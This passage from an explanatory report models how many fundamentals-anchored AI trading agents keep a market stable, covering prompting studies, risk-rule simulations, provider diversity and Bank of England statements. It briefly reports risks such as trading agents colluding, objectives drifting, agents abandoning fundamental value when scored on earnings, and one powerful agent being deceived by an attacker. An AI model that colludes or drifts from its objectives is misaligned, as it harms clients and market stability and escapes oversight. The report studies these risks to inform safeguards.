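In a discussion, the operator measures conformity strength by showing agents different majorities, and uses the tipping-point formula instead.

### A worked case with 100 agents

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hundred agents trade a stock worth $100 every few minutes, so interest is negligible, and the price adjusts until buying and selling balance. The trial runs give these results:

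- Trend followers have a trend factor of 1.4.
- Anchored agents trade one share per dollar of gap, and trend followers trade one share per dollar of expected price change.
- Each anchored agent's estimate of value is typically $4 off, and its error lasts long enough for the price to settle.
- The correlation between these errors is 0.5.

By the earlier threshold formula, the price stops diverging when more than 1 − 1/1.4 (about 28.6%) of the agents are anchored, which takes 29 agents. Halving an error within five rounds takes 38 anchored agents.

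Keeping the price typically within $5 of value takes more, because trend followers magnify the anchored agents' mistakes. If the anchored agents' average estimate is wrong by e, the price settles at an error of

*n*e/(1 − (1 − *n*)g)

With 38 anchored agents, their average estimate is typically $2.87 off and the price $8.25 off. With 49, their average estimate is $2.86 off, but fewer trend followers magnify the error, so the price is $4.90 off. The first estimate for this target is therefore 49. A target of $2 would be impossible to meet, since even 100 of these anchored agents would typically leave the price $2.84 off.

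The table shows what happens if one measurement is wrong.

| What is actually true | Anchored agents needed | Typical price error with 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Every measurement is right | 49 | $4.90 |
| The trend factor is 1.6 | 59 | $7.61 |
| Anchored agents trade half as much as measured | 66 | $17.07 |
| The error correlation is 0.9 | 63 | $6.51 |
| The errors are independent | 32 | $0.98 |

Overestimating how much the anchored agents trade is the most damaging error here. If they trade at half strength, the price diverges unless more than 44% of agents are anchored, so a population with 49% is only just stable. Repeating the calculation with the worst plausible value of each measurement is safer than adding a fixed margin to the answer.

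### Testing the estimate

The calculation assumes that anchored agents can find the truth and that they stay anchored. The operator can test the first assumption by starting the price at $130 and giving every agent a false report that supports that price. The anchored agents should have to find the company's accounts themselves, as they would in the deployment. If the operator tells them that the stock is worth $100, the test can't detect the failure that Ross and colleagues found, in which agents traded toward a false value. To run the same test on a panel, the operator can start with 95% of its members supporting a false answer.

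For the second assumption, the operator lets agents see what each strategy has earned and switch strategies during a long boom. If a quarter of the anchored agents become trend followers, the population needs to start with 66 anchored agents to have 49 left. If 21 of the original 49 switch, the price runs away.

Agents' written plans may give an early warning. Ouyang and Sui had a language model score these plans from 0 to 1 for various kinds of reasoning. The score for buying to resell at a higher price was about 0.2 higher when the stock was overpriced. However, the scoring model was also given the price and the fundamental value, so the visible overpricing may account for part of the difference. An operator who uses this method should hide the price from the scoring model.

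Ten runs without a bubble are too few to show that a population is stable, because bubbles could still occur in about a quarter of all runs. To be 95% confident that bubbles occur in fewer than 5% of runs, an operator needs 59 runs in a row without one.

The estimate also goes out of date when the model changes. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe a workshop on firms that rely on a few AI providers and have limited knowledge of when and how those providers update their models. Such a firm may not know that its measurements are out of date.

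### Ways to need fewer anchored agents

Some changes reduce the estimate directly. The table applies them one at a time to the worked case.

| Change | Anchored agents needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | – |
| Anchored agents trade twice as much per dollar of gap | 32 | They lose more if they are wrong or too early |
| Anchored agents trade five times as much | 17 | The same, and a few agents hold most of the influence |
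| The trend factor falls from 1.4 to 1.2 | 32 | Someone has to change the other agents |
| The error correlation falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 40 | The operator must pay for separate sources and check that they are separate |

Giving anchored agents more weight only when the gap is large would limit the drawbacks in normal times. Like the robots in the 2005 laboratory market, agents weighted this way can limit large swings but can't keep the price accurate.

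Separate sources reduce the shared errors that adding agents can't remove. But it is hard to ensure that sources are independent, because a rewritten copy of a report can look like a separate report.

Protecting anchored agents from short-run scoring helps keep them in place, though it doesn't reduce the 49. Shleifer and Vishny's model supports this for traders who manage other people's money. The evidence for AI agents is less direct, but scoring by recent earnings would have rewarded Gemini-3-Flash for abandoning the fundamental value. The drawback is that a bad agent also stays in place longer. Operators could limit this by scoring agents against facts that become known later, such as the dividend a company actually pays.

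Cheaper checking matters most if agents choose their own strategies. In Brock and Hommes' switching model, anchored agents gain nothing from checking while the price is correct. With a switching sensitivity of 1, 49% of agents would then stay anchored only if checking cost less than about 4 cents per round. Even if checking were free, only 50% would stay anchored, which is too few to supply the 66 agents needed when allowing for switching. An operator who needs that many has to assign agents to check prices and pay for their checks, however little those agents gain from checking.

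Staggered timing helps where agents trade in rounds, because agents that take turns are less likely to overshoot. But they respond more slowly when the value really changes.

### Telling agents not to extrapolate

Ouyang and Sui tested instructions that encouraged or discouraged twenty habits of thought. Every agent in a market got the same instruction. The stock was worth 14, and its average price was 16.96 when agents got no extra instruction.

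| Habit | Average price when discouraged | Average price when encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating past prices | 14.73 | 20.15 |
| Believing that "this time is different" | 14.91 | 22.53 |
| Trading on momentum | 15.44 | 22.28 |
| Buying to resell at a higher price | 15.44 | 22.02 |
| Following the crowd | 16.46 | 17.06 |

These figures are almost certainly prices, although Ouyang and Sui sometimes treat them as scores for the agents' reasoning. The starting figure is the same for every habit, and the paper compares the results with the stock's value.

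Discouraging extrapolation cut the average overpricing by 75%, from 2.96 to 0.73, and discouraging momentum trading cut it by about half. Nine of the twenty prompts that discouraged a behavior had a statistically significant effect. The prompt against following the crowd didn't, which suggests these agents were mostly reacting to prices instead of copying one another.

Adding this instruction costs almost nothing per agent, and Ouyang and Sui suggest that regulators could require it. But an owner whose agent profits from riding bubbles has a reason to leave it out. Every agent in the experiment received the instruction, so the results don't show what happens when only some do.

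The results also don't show how far the trend factor fell. The momentum prompt told agents to give less weight to recent trends, but it also told them to prioritize the stock's constant value, so it may have worked partly by turning trend followers into anchored agents. An average price can also be close to 14 because periods of overpricing and underpricing cancel out.

### When agents share a rule for selling

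Anchored agents may also have to absorb sales unrelated to trends. Many investment services sell automatically when risk rises. Kohli simulated a market in which AI agents manage clients' savings and follow such rules.

The market has 20 large US stocks, with underlying returns resampled from real returns between 1990 and 2022. The agents manage 5% of the market. They are simple programs, not language models, but Kohli used measurements by Ross and colleagues to set the correlation between the agents' views. One AI provider supplies the views of 80.5% of the agents, which matches its share of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026.

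Every agent checks its client's risk daily. Half cut their stock holdings when volatility rises above a target, and three in ten halve their holdings after a loss of more than 15%. They all estimate volatility the same way, so many sell on the same day. Their sales lower prices and raise volatility, which can trigger more sales.

Kohli measures extreme selling by the five-day market fall that the agents cause in the worst 1% of cases. The fall was about 1.4% when the agents managed 5% of the market and 2.2% when they managed 15%. The next table shows how several remedies changed this fall, with 95% margins of error. The last column gives the change in clients' risk-adjusted yearly return.

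| Remedy | Extreme selling | Clients' return, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% (±5) | +0.03 (±0.22) |
| Much more personalized views | +6% (±3) | +0.41 (±0.13) |
| Large random variation in views | +12% (±4) | −2.26 (±0.26) |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% (±6) | +0.40 (±0.13) |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% (±6) | −0.02 (±0.28) |
| A limit on AI trading in busy periods | −35% (±4) | 0.00 (±0.21) |
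| Spread trades, different settings and the limit together | −63% (±4) | +0.36 (±0.34) |

The combination cut extreme selling by 59% to 70% under 14 alternative sets of assumptions. The gain for clients was less reliable, so Kohli concludes only that they suffer no measurable cost. The limit takes effect when AI trading passes 20% of a stock's normal daily volume. It applied on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two remedies.

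Changing the agents' beliefs did so little because beliefs mostly determine which stocks they prefer. Suppose 100 agents each hold $1,000 of stock, split between two companies. If they all come to prefer the second company and each move $100 into it from the first, the first company's price falls and the second's rises, but the agents have sold no stock overall. If a risk rule requires them all to cut their holdings by 10%, they sell $10,000 of stock at once, even if they disagree completely about the two companies.

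When Kohli made agents trade more strongly on their views, extreme moves in individual stocks grew from 3.9% to 4.9%, but extreme selling of the whole market hardly changed.

The best remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent used a volatility target, giving the agents different settings cut extreme selling by 65%, and spreading out their trades cut it by 19%. When every agent sold after a large loss, spreading out trades cut extreme selling by 34%, and different settings had no clear effect.

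Kohli also replayed past crashes with AI agents managing 10% of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, or about 2.5 with the combined remedy, though the second figure is very uncertain. They didn't deepen the 2008 crash, because they sold early and started buying again before the market reached its lowest point.

The model has no anchored agents. Other investors appear only in the formula for how far each trade moves the price, so the study can't show how many anchored agents these remedies would replace. It does suggest that reducing forced sales may be easier than finding enough agents to buy what others are forced to sell. One of the remedies, a limit on all AI trading, could also stop anchored agents from buying in a crash. Exempting trades that move a price toward the asset's value would solve this only if the people enforcing the limit knew that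 value.

### Does it help to use different models?

In Kohli's simulations, extreme selling didn't fall when agents' views were completely independent. Among agents with strong views, it was 2.05% with independent views and 1.44% with a single provider. That difference depends on how Kohli models price impact, and it mostly disappears if each extra sale moves the price by the same amount. These results contrast with a common concern among researchers and officials about too many firms using similar AI. For example, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report for the European Systemic Risk Board, that similar models can lead to correlated investments and amplified market reactions.

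The studies disagree partly because they consider different failures. Kohli also gave agents five days of falsely pessimistic views. When the error affected one provider, the market fell by up to 1.05% if that provider supplied 80% of the agents, but by only 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. When the error affected every provider, the market fell by 1.2% to 1.3% in both cases. Using several providers therefore protects against a fault in one of them, but not against a false report that misleads all of them, such as Wang and Saxena's headline.

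Using different models can also make anchored agents more accurate as a group. With the error correlations that Begin and colleagues measured, the worked case would need 55 anchored agents if they were copies of one model (correlation 0.68) and 46 if they used different models (0.40). This reduction is worthwhile, but smaller than the one from doubling how much each agent trades.

### Relying on a few powerful anchored agents

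Giving each anchored agent more weight reduces the number needed but makes the price more dependent on each one. In the worked case, a single anchored agent could keep the typical error at $5 by trading 198 times as much per dollar of gap as each of the others, but the price would run away if that agent went offline. With 49 ordinary anchored agents, the price would typically stay within $5 of value even if one went offline.

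False information is just as dangerous. If the single agent overestimated the value by $20, the price would settle about $25 too high, while the same mistake by one of 49 agents would raise it by about 70 cents. An attacker would therefore need to deceive only one agent instead of dozens.

The 49 agents provide this protection only if they can fail separately. If they all use one data service and it overstates the value by $20, the price settles about $34 too high. An operator who wants fewer, stronger agents should therefore divide the weight between several that use different sources, and have them stop trading when those sources disagree. However, a false source could then stop the anchored agents from trading even if none of them accepted its value.

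### What regulators have said

In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warns that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift. Breeden says trading firms still mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

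The speech raises several safeguards without committing to them. One is to build public policy objectives into the agents' goals. An agent whose goals included keeping prices near value would be an anchored agent, though its owner might have to accept lower profits. Another is a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch, which would limit or stop trading if faulty AI caused a crash. This would restrict anchored agents too, but give them time to check the facts.

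Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that in a May 2024 speech Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, said trading agents could collude or worsen market volatility. According to Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*, Hall told lawmakers in October 2025 that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though herding was a possible one. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that in November 2026 Hall again warned of collusion and volatility, and also of a threat to liquidity. With less liquidity, fewer traders would be willing to buy when others are selling, which is when a market most needs anchored agents.

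Cecchetti and colleagues rank the difficulty of monitoring AI as the feature most likely to worsen systemic risk, ahead of dependence on a few providers and the use of similar models. They propose stronger circuit breakers, adjusted capital and liquidity requirements, and changes to central banks' liquidity facilities. Emergency lending could help anchored traders who have run out of money, as traders can in Shleifer and Vishny's model. Capital requirements that tightened during a crash could instead force them to sell.

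The Financial Policy Committee still considers the use of AI agents in systemically important functions limited, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In an October 2026 survey of financial firms, 80% of those that answered in full used agents to support human decisions and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

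Regulators therefore have some time to run experiments first. In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are simulating a market in which language models act as portfolio managers. According to a BIS poster, the project's aims include finding out what makes the agents' behavior correlated, comparing them with rule-based traders and testing ways to change what they do.
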